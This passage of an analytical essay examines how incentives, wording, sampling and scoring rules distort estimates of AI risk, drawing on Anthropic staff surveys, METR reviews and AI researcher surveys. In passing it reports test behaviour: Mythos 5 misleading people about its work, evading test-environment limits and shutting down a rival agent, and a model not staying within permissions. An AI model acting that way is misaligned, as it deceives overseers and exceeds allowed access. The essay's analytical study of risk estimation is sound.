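A "no" also meant only "less than 50%", so sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result. A 40% chance is far above the 10% cutoff for stronger safeguards for the developer described earlier, which considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

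### How well people judge what AI does for them

In the 2025 trial behind METR's doubts about calibration, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterward believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

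The slowdown is out of date. METR continued with newer tools and said in early 2026 that programmers were probably working faster with AI than they had been in 2025. It could no longer measure the effect well, because many programmers were unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The more durable finding is that the programmers misjudged the direction of the effect on work they had just finished, although nobody can say whether people in 2026 are as far off.

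They also overrated the AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their answers would have made Opus 4.6 look closer to the threshold than it was. The two problems METR raised with the survey would therefore bias answers in opposite directions. The framing would lower them and overconfidence in AI would raise them, so the net effect is unknown.

Staff have since reported larger productivity gains. In October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says "up to" 12 times.) METR called these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into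 them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Over the year from October 2025, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

These two numbers can both be right. If AI makes people 12 times faster on a share s of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

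1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

which is 1.9 when s is about 52%. Employees who think of the tasks they hand to the model will report 12, even if they then spend most of the day on the other half. A survey that asks about personal productivity and a threshold that concerns the pace of progress measure quite different things.

### An underestimate in July?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a rare comparison between a company's judgment and a later, more thorough one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", though the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found noticeably less conviction behind the rating.

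In November, after a review with far more access to the company's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

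METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, AI alone brought it to 1.8, just short of a doubling. METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts the pace due to AI alone between 1.24 and 2.6. Honest people could therefore disagree about whether AI's contribution met the April wording, which Anthropic revised again in August.

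The staff may therefore have underestimated their models when a higher estimate would have been awkward, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, METR's figure is for October, and Anthropic had trained further models by then. Second, people with no product to release were also surprised, and a bias toward release can't explain their error. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

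ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis, including how it measures up to its safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. That gives employees who hold shares more reason to care how the company looks, though a fast research program might raise the share price as easily as a low risk rating would.

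### Less time to test

A pending release can also lower a risk estimate by leaving less time to find problems, even if it doesn't affect anyone's judgment. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing, and that some staff and outside testers had only days, compared with months for earlier testers. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, such as automated tests.

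The value of a short test depends on how long a dangerous ability takes to find. Suppose 10% of models have such an ability, and testers need two months on average to find it, with the same chance of finding it every day. A one-week test finds the ability in 11% of the models that have it, and a six-month test finds it in 95%. If a six-month test finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.6%, but if a one-week test finds nothing, it falls only to 9%. The short test creates a bias if the evaluator writes "we found no evidence of the ability" instead of reporting 9%, and readers interpret this as they would the six-month result.

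In the Opus 4.6 tests, the model's best speed-up on the code task was 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, just under the level that the company equates with eight hours of expert work. It reached 427 times with experimental scaffolding, well beyond the level for forty hours. If nobody had had time to try the second setup, the model would have looked much weaker.

Time also complicated a trial in which experts with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6, compared with 5.6 in the earlier trial of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic described the newer model as slightly less helpful. But the experts had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may account for some of the difference. Anthropic had also lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures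 to 1.8, so protocols had to contain fewer failures before the result counted as dangerous. The Opus 4.6 result was well above both thresholds, so neither the shorter trial nor the new threshold is likely to have changed the conclusion, though either could change it for a result closer to the threshold.

The company was also concerned that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyze the results. It thought the risk was small for this model, but warned that when schedules are compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

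Former employees make broader claims, which are harder to weigh. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies in their culture. Robinson knew how OpenAI wrote its reports, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff, and he doesn't say in the quoted remarks that anyone skewed an estimate.

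### Unwelcome verdicts

If the wish to release models always won, companies would not publish higher risk ratings or withhold finished products. They have done both.

For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to how models behaved in tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of a test environment, and shut down a rival when several AI agents had to compete. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that one of its filters had a gap for eleven months.

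This is good evidence that the company will report bad news about itself, but weaker evidence that its estimates are unbiased, because a rating that is consistently too low can still go up when the risk does. Reporting a higher rating was also easier than it would be just before a launch, since the report covered models as they stood a month earlier, Mythos 5 was already out, and Anthropic considers even the higher rating acceptable.

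Withholding a model costs a company more than releasing it, but Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require this, and it still judged catastrophic risks to be low overall. The release decision was more cautious than the risk rating alone would suggest.

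In a more recent case, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Here an unfavorable finding reached the people in charge and led them to stop a launch. They made the decision after several widely reported incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, when another accident would have been exceptionally damaging. If Weber's account of asymmetric loss is right, the same staff would have leaned further toward caution that September than a year earlier. The episode therefore doesn't show how they judge a model when a delay seems worse to them than an accident.

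### The missing comparison

Anthropic describes no random assignment in any of its three surveys, so there is no comparison group of staff who believed nothing depended on their answers. The company could easily run an experiment before a release. It could tell a random half of the respondents that their answers would help decide the model's safety level, and tell the others, truthfully, that their answers were for research and would not be shared with anyone involved in the decision until after the release.

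The small number of people is a more serious obstacle. Sixteen employees could be split into two groups of eight. If four people in one group said that a replacement was likely and nobody in the other did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 31% to 10% in the share of high answers, the company would need nearly 60 people in each group. It could also combine several smaller surveys if it asked the same question each time.

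## How wording, selection and affiliation shape surveys of AI experts

Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people instead of sixteen, and few of them have a model waiting for release, so pressure from release decisions should bias the results much less. Other distortions remain. For example, changing how people were asked has moved one median estimate by a factor of 750,000.

### Percentages and odds

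In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months estimating the chances of various disasters and trying to persuade one another. The participants were 89 *superforecasters*, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and similar fields. They first made estimates alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

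By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap, and neither group has since proved clearly more accurate on the tournament's short-term questions. Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

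Karger and his colleagues then asked college graduates from the general public the extinction question. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

The drop is about five percentage points, roughly the size of the severity effect in the first orchard experiment. But near a release threshold, the ratio between the two answers is what matters, and it is very large. With the threshold p* at 0.1%, one answer is fifty times too high for a release and the other is thousands of times below the limit.

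We can't determine from the experiment what caused the drop, because the researchers changed two things at once. Grace notes in her *FAQ* on a survey described below that the people who answered in odds had also read examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The odds format alone might lower estimates, since "1 in 15 million" is easier to write than 0.0000067%. The examples alone might also lower them, because someone who has just read about lightning may reason that the end of humanity must be even less likely. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. A fifth group could read about common misfortunes, such as heart disease, to test whether those raise estimates.

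We also don't know which answer is better. Someone who types 5% may only mean "small", but a list of very rare events also suggests what sort of number to give.

The researchers did not try both formats on the tournament's experts, so nobody knows whether AI researchers would react the same way. Grace doubts they would. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, whereas many researchers answer 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express one in a million. Her argument is good for people who have a tiny number in mind, but weaker for people who have no number in mind and choose 5% because it looks low on a scale from 0 to 100.

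She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't, even though they have had more time to come across comparisons with other rare events. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, so we can't infer much from this about how further thought changes an estimate.

### Wordings that should agree

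AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues took part. Each was supposed to get one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts also asked everyone to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

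| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

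The second row should not be higher than the first, because extinction from failing to control AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Yet its mean is 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round had the same pattern in smaller samples, with means of 20.5% for the narrower event and 15.7% for the broader one.

Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to picture. Some researchers may also have read the question as "if we can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", and a higher answer to that question would be sensible. Each researcher saw only one wording, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the gap is not evidence that anyone wanted a particular answer.

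In the last row, by contrast, the mean is surprisingly low, at little more than half that of the first row. It should be at least as high, leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause earlier, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question assumes very capable machines. Respondents who must divide 100% among outcomes can see the good ones on the same screen and have to leave room for them. The median is still 5%, so the format seems to have affected mainly people who would otherwise have given high answers.

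Answers about dates are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability of this happening within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's answers imply a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. Nobody has an obvious reason to want one version of the survey to give later dates than the other, so an effect this large can arise without any motive.

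The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% for the general question, twice the 2023 median. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can exaggerate small changes because people favor round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the next answer up is 10%, the median is 5%, but if two of them switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites what appears to be the same survey and gives its quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

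Pooling the three wordings gave a mean of 18.2% in the new round, almost the same as for the general question. Wording may still have mattered, because pooling can hide effects that cancel out. The pooled mean for 2023 works out at 16.6%, also close to that year's general question, because the control wording raised it and the 100-year limit lowered it.

Surveys that look comparable often define the catastrophe differently, too. The tournament counted only extinction, while AI Impacts also includes permanent disempowerment. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the 272 experts in the MIT study mentioned earlier gave a 10% chance to a much less severe outcome, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years without further safeguards. Other surveys ask for phrases instead of probabilities. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the trade outlet Cybernews,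 summarized in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but someone who thinks the chance is 2% could honestly choose either phrase.

### Who answers

Most researchers invited to such a survey don't respond. This skews the results only if they would have answered differently from those who did respond. The resulting error is called *non-response bias*.

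Suppose a survey team invites 20,000 researchers. Of these, 4,000 are worried and would put the risk at 30%, and the other 16,000 would put it at 5%. The true mean is 10%. Now let 30% of the worried researchers reply, but only 10% of the rest. The team receives 1,200 answers of 30% and 1,600 answers of 5%, and the mean is

(1,200 × 30% + 1,600 × 5%) / 2,800 = 15.7%

The survey overstates the mean by more than half. As with any shared bias, inviting more people would not reduce this error. The median, however, is 5% both among the 2,800 who replied and among all 20,000.

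AI Impacts had a similar response in 2023, when 2,778 people, or 15% of those it reached, took part, and it took several steps to avoid this problem. It wrote to every author it could find, offered $50, sent reminders and described the survey's topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that it included a question about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Grace therefore finds it implausible that many unconcerned researchers quit when they saw what the survey was about.

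Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%. Only about a tenth of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

That is a convincing defense of the median. It is a weaker defense of the mean, which a minority with very high answers can pull up, as in the example. The 85% who didn't take part could also, in principle, have changed the mean substantially. If all of them would have answered 0%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.4%, and if all would have answered 30%, it would be about 28%. Neither is remotely likely, but only checks like Grace's can show that, because the survey's size can't rule them out.

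Some of the known imbalances suggest an underestimate. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who replied gave a median of 10%. Women also replied less often, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

Surveys also miss people who are never invited. AI Impacts finds its respondents through publications, and the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less in the venues it draws from. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks employees of these companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. The largest surveys therefore contain the least data on the people whose estimates feed into release decisions.

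### Asking what worries people most

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and got an apparently opposite result. The team asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the open-ended replies by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 replies concerned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). She presents this as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

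The open-question result corrects the idea that researchers think about little besides extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts estimates. If 100 researchers all believed that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of filling the internet with convincing lies, every one of them might name misinformation as the biggest worry. Nobody would then mention extinction in response to the open question, even though their median answer to a closed question about its probability would be 5%.

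In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' surveys, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Yet the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment.

A closed question can draw a number from someone who had never considered the matter, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its questions for a related reason. An open question misses any concern that a person ranks second. The 3.4% is also not a count of everyone who worries about a catastrophe, because a researcher who fears that terrorists will design a virus with an AI system might have been counted under malicious use, and another 4.0% of replies concerned alignment and control.

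The surveys may also differ in who replied. Grace puts the response rate of a similarly large survey from 2025, apparently this one, at 4%. Asking the same people both questions would remove that difference and show how many researchers see a substantial chance of extinction but worry more about something else.

### Industry, universities and safety research

In this kind of survey, researchers in industry don't give lower risk estimates than academics, which suggests that working for an AI company doesn't lower people's estimates. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment in both groups. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful, giving a median of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. In the London survey, about the same share of each group named existential risk.

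This is evidence against a large and general industry effect. It is much weaker evidence about the leading developers, because "industry" includes people who use AI to route parcels or detect fraud, and a high estimate of extinction risk doesn't threaten their employers. Two groups can also have the same median but differ at the extremes.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how far they agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", the average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among safety researchers. The difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The difference between safety researchers and everyone else is too large for that, but there were probably only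 seven safety researchers, since all their reported averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of them came from the fellowship that paid for the study.

Field also tested how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23, about 5% of the variance). Another was *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

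Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His evidence that knowledge causes concern is only a correlation, which would also appear if people who find the danger credible go on to read about it while others see no reason to. His survey also tested whether reading could change views, in a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news story about AI, and asked for their views before and after. None of the texts had a significant effect. This doesn't refute his claim, because with about 20 people per text he could have detected only a large shift, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years in a field.

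As with Roosevelt's voters, what people wanted was related to what they believed. Field asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the turn-it-off statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Wishful thinking would explain the difference, but so would consistency, since anyone who thinks an off switch will always work has less reason to wait.

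### Whose motive?

People on each side of the argument over AI risk accuse the other of distorting its estimates. Some say companies and their employees understate the danger because high estimates invite regulation and delay products. Others say safety researchers overstate it because their grants and standing depend on there being a danger to study. Critics also accuse developers of overstating the danger, either to advertise their products' power or to bring about rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

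Both charges came up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the leader of one of Anthropic's safety teams responded by publicly putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

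Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, and if he is right, the executives' public statements understate their beliefs. But he is one person, describing colleagues he had just accused of gambling with people's lives. The team leader's estimate is hard to explain if employees always protect their employer, but it is consistent with the marketing theory.

A critic can find a motive to explain almost any estimate. If a developer says 20%, the critic can call it advertising, and if it says 1%, an attempt to reassure regulators. The critic can likewise say that a safety researcher who answers 20% wants a grant, or that one who answers 1% wants a job at a developer. Because the critic can explain any answer after hearing it, the answer isn't evidence for or against the explanation. A motive becomes evidence only if it made the observed answer more likely than it would otherwise have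 been. To check that, the critic has to say whether the motive would raise or lower the estimate before seeing it.

Some versions are clear enough to test. One is that people in industry give lower estimates than academics, which the AI Impacts medians did not support. Another, which follows from Coxon's claim, is that executives would give higher estimates in an anonymous survey than in interviews.

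Survey organizers can be suspected of bias, as can the people they survey. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, funded the 2023 survey. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that it would be strange to pay researchers about $100,000 to reduce non-response bias while hoping for a biased result. But the lack of an incentive is only partly reassuring, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments gave biased private figures even when they weren't trying to please anyone. The vague invitation and the random wordings protect better against bias because they work regardless of what the organizers hope to find.

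### Telling motive from self-selection

Like forensic experts, AI researchers may choose work that suits views they already hold. Measuring how much of the gap in views between two professions comes from the job would require surveying the same people before and after they start it.

Suppose students who later join AI companies put the risk at 6% on average while still at university, and those who stay in academia put it at 9%. Two years later the averages are 5% and 10%, so the gap has grown from three points to five. Self-selection accounts for the initial three points, and the job may account for the other two. A single survey at the end would have found the five-point gap but could not have separated these two effects.

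Even this comparison has a weakness, since people may change jobs because their views are already changing. To avoid this problem, an AI safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them at random and survey all of them a year later. Comparing the estimates of accepted and rejected applicants would show the effect of a year in the field, but it would not separate the influence of what people learned there from that of what they came to want.

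To isolate the financial motive, a researcher needs a change in what people stand to gain or lose that doesn't change what they know about AI. For example, if a company decides long in advance when employees may sell their shares, a survey could collect estimates shortly before that date and again after some employees have sold. Those who sold have less to lose than before from bad news about the company, but know about as much as colleagues who kept their shares. The decision to sell may itself reflect worry, so it would be better to compare employees whose sale dates fall in different months for purely administrative reasons.

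If an individual's estimate typically varies at random by ten percentage points between two surveys, a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect of a job. That sample is large but not unrealistic. AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses in its latest round and recruited from the same six publication venues as in 2023, so some researchers have probably taken part in both. Linking their answers would be a start, but AI Impacts would need a way to recognize them across rounds, and it promises respondents anonymous results.

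## What calibration can and cannot check

Comparing surveys can show that wording or self-selection changes the answers, but not which answer is right. Finding that out requires comparing estimates with outcomes, which is much easier for common events than for rare ones.

### Measuring calibration

A researcher measures calibration by grouping a forecaster's predictions by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. If the forecaster gave 10% to each of 100 independent events and 18 happened, her estimates in that range are probably too low. A calibrated forecaster would see between 5 and 16 happen about 95% of the time.

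A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 10 of 100 AI models will malfunction seriously after release. One forecaster gives every model a 10% chance of malfunctioning. Another gives 50% to 20 models, including the 10 that will malfunction, and 0% to the other 80. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps a developer decide which models to hold back.

Scoring rules reward the second forecaster's extra knowledge. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score*, written here as a penalty, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The first forecaster averages 0.09 on the Brier score and 0.33 on the logarithmic score, and the second averages 0.05 and 0.14.

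| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules score small probabilities very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets nearly the same Brier score as one who gave it 1%, but her logarithmic penalty is 50% larger.

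### Why honest reporting pays, and when it stops paying

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r. Her expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r = q. Her expected logarithmic penalty is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q. Under either rule, she expects the lowest penalty when she reports what she believes, so both are *proper scoring rules*.

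Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy only if she has nothing else to gain from her answer. Suppose an employee believes a release carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe and considers reporting 0.05%. Her company deducts $10,000 from her pay for every point of penalty. The false report raises her expected deduction by about 2 cents under the Brier score and $13 under the logarithmic score. If it makes a $5,000 release bonus ten percentage points more likely, it raises her expected bonus by $500.

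To outweigh that bonus, the company would have to deduct about $220 million per point under the Brier score, or $390,000 under the logarithmic score. Even at the logarithmic rate, she would owe about $3 million if she reported 0.05% and the catastrophe happened, which few employees could pay. Removing the bonus would be far cheaper.

Scoring fails for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. A forecaster can therefore be penalized only if extinction doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, that penalty is r², where r is the probability she reported. It is smallest at zero, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would report 0% whatever she believed.

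### What training has achieved

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock that won the first two years of a US government forecasting tournament. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. The training covered more than calibration, so we can't credit the whole gain to better calibration.

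The questions included whether a ruler would fall, whether an armed conflict would break out and what a commodity would cost. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts across 200 questions. This measure scores forecasts of 1% and 0.001% the same, because both are below 50%.

The Brier score has nearly the same problem. If the true probability of an event is 0.1%, moving a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the expected score by only 0.00008. A 10% improvement on a typical score of 0.2 is 0.02, about 250 times as large. Training could therefore have improved forecasters' small probabilities, or made them somewhat worse, without visibly changing the overall result.

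Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge this gap in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they list the choice of scoring rules for very unlikely events among the problems that a tournament on existential risk would have to solve. They also propose exercises in simulated worlds, where people could practice judging probabilities below 1%. Participants would get feedback because a simulation can run thousands of times, but it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to AI risk.

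### How many quiet years would be enough?

If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. A clean record rejects a rate of p at the 95% level once that chance falls to 5%, which requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An investigator needs 299 cases without an event to reject a 1% rate, and 2,995 to reject a 0.1% rate. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the risk was below the earlier release threshold of 0.1%. Making that many releases would take a century at thirty a year.

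The cases would also have to be independent, and AI releases aren't. Developers train successive models with similar methods and protect them with similar safeguards, so one undiscovered flaw could affect them all.

A single release provides almost no information about which expert's risk estimate is right unless it ends in catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%. If nothing happens, the odds that the second expert is right rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or less than 1%. If the catastrophe happens, those odds fall by a factor of ten, but too late to help with the decision. The estimates therefore have to be checked indirectly, mainly by looking at each forecaster's record on other questions.

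### How forecasters did on AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the previous section, which asked 172 questions, many with short deadlines. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 to resolve. AI advanced faster than either group of participants had expected.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
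|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. The four results are far from independent, since one unexpectedly fast advance in language models could explain them all, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

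Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts did better on AI and worse here, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that never predicts a catastrophe will likewise score well until one happens.

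More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the best score an AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025.

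The apparent five years of progress within weeks was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader commented. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the experts' 14% would have been about two. The previous four best models had solved one each, or three different problems in total. The experts underestimated progress by three programming problems, and a model's score could easily differ by that many on another set of 15.

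The panel's forecasts of how long a task AI can handle were closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. METR's best measurement was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April and had risen to 3.1 hours by 8 May. The forecasts may still prove too low, since most of the predicted increase happened within three weeks, with more than seven months of the year left.

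### From capability to catastrophe

An expert who underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate its dangers. One way to see how much this matters is to divide the risk into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous ability) × P(catastrophe, given the ability)

This leaves out catastrophes that don't require the ability. Suppose a superforecaster gives 10% to the first part and 2% to the second, for a total of 0.2%. After seeing how the questions resolved, she raises the first part to 25%, which brings her total to 0.5%. An AI expert who gave 25% to the first part all along and 40% to the second has a total of 10%. The two now agree about capabilities, but their totals still differ by a factor of twenty because they disagree about the second part, which a mathematics test can't settle.

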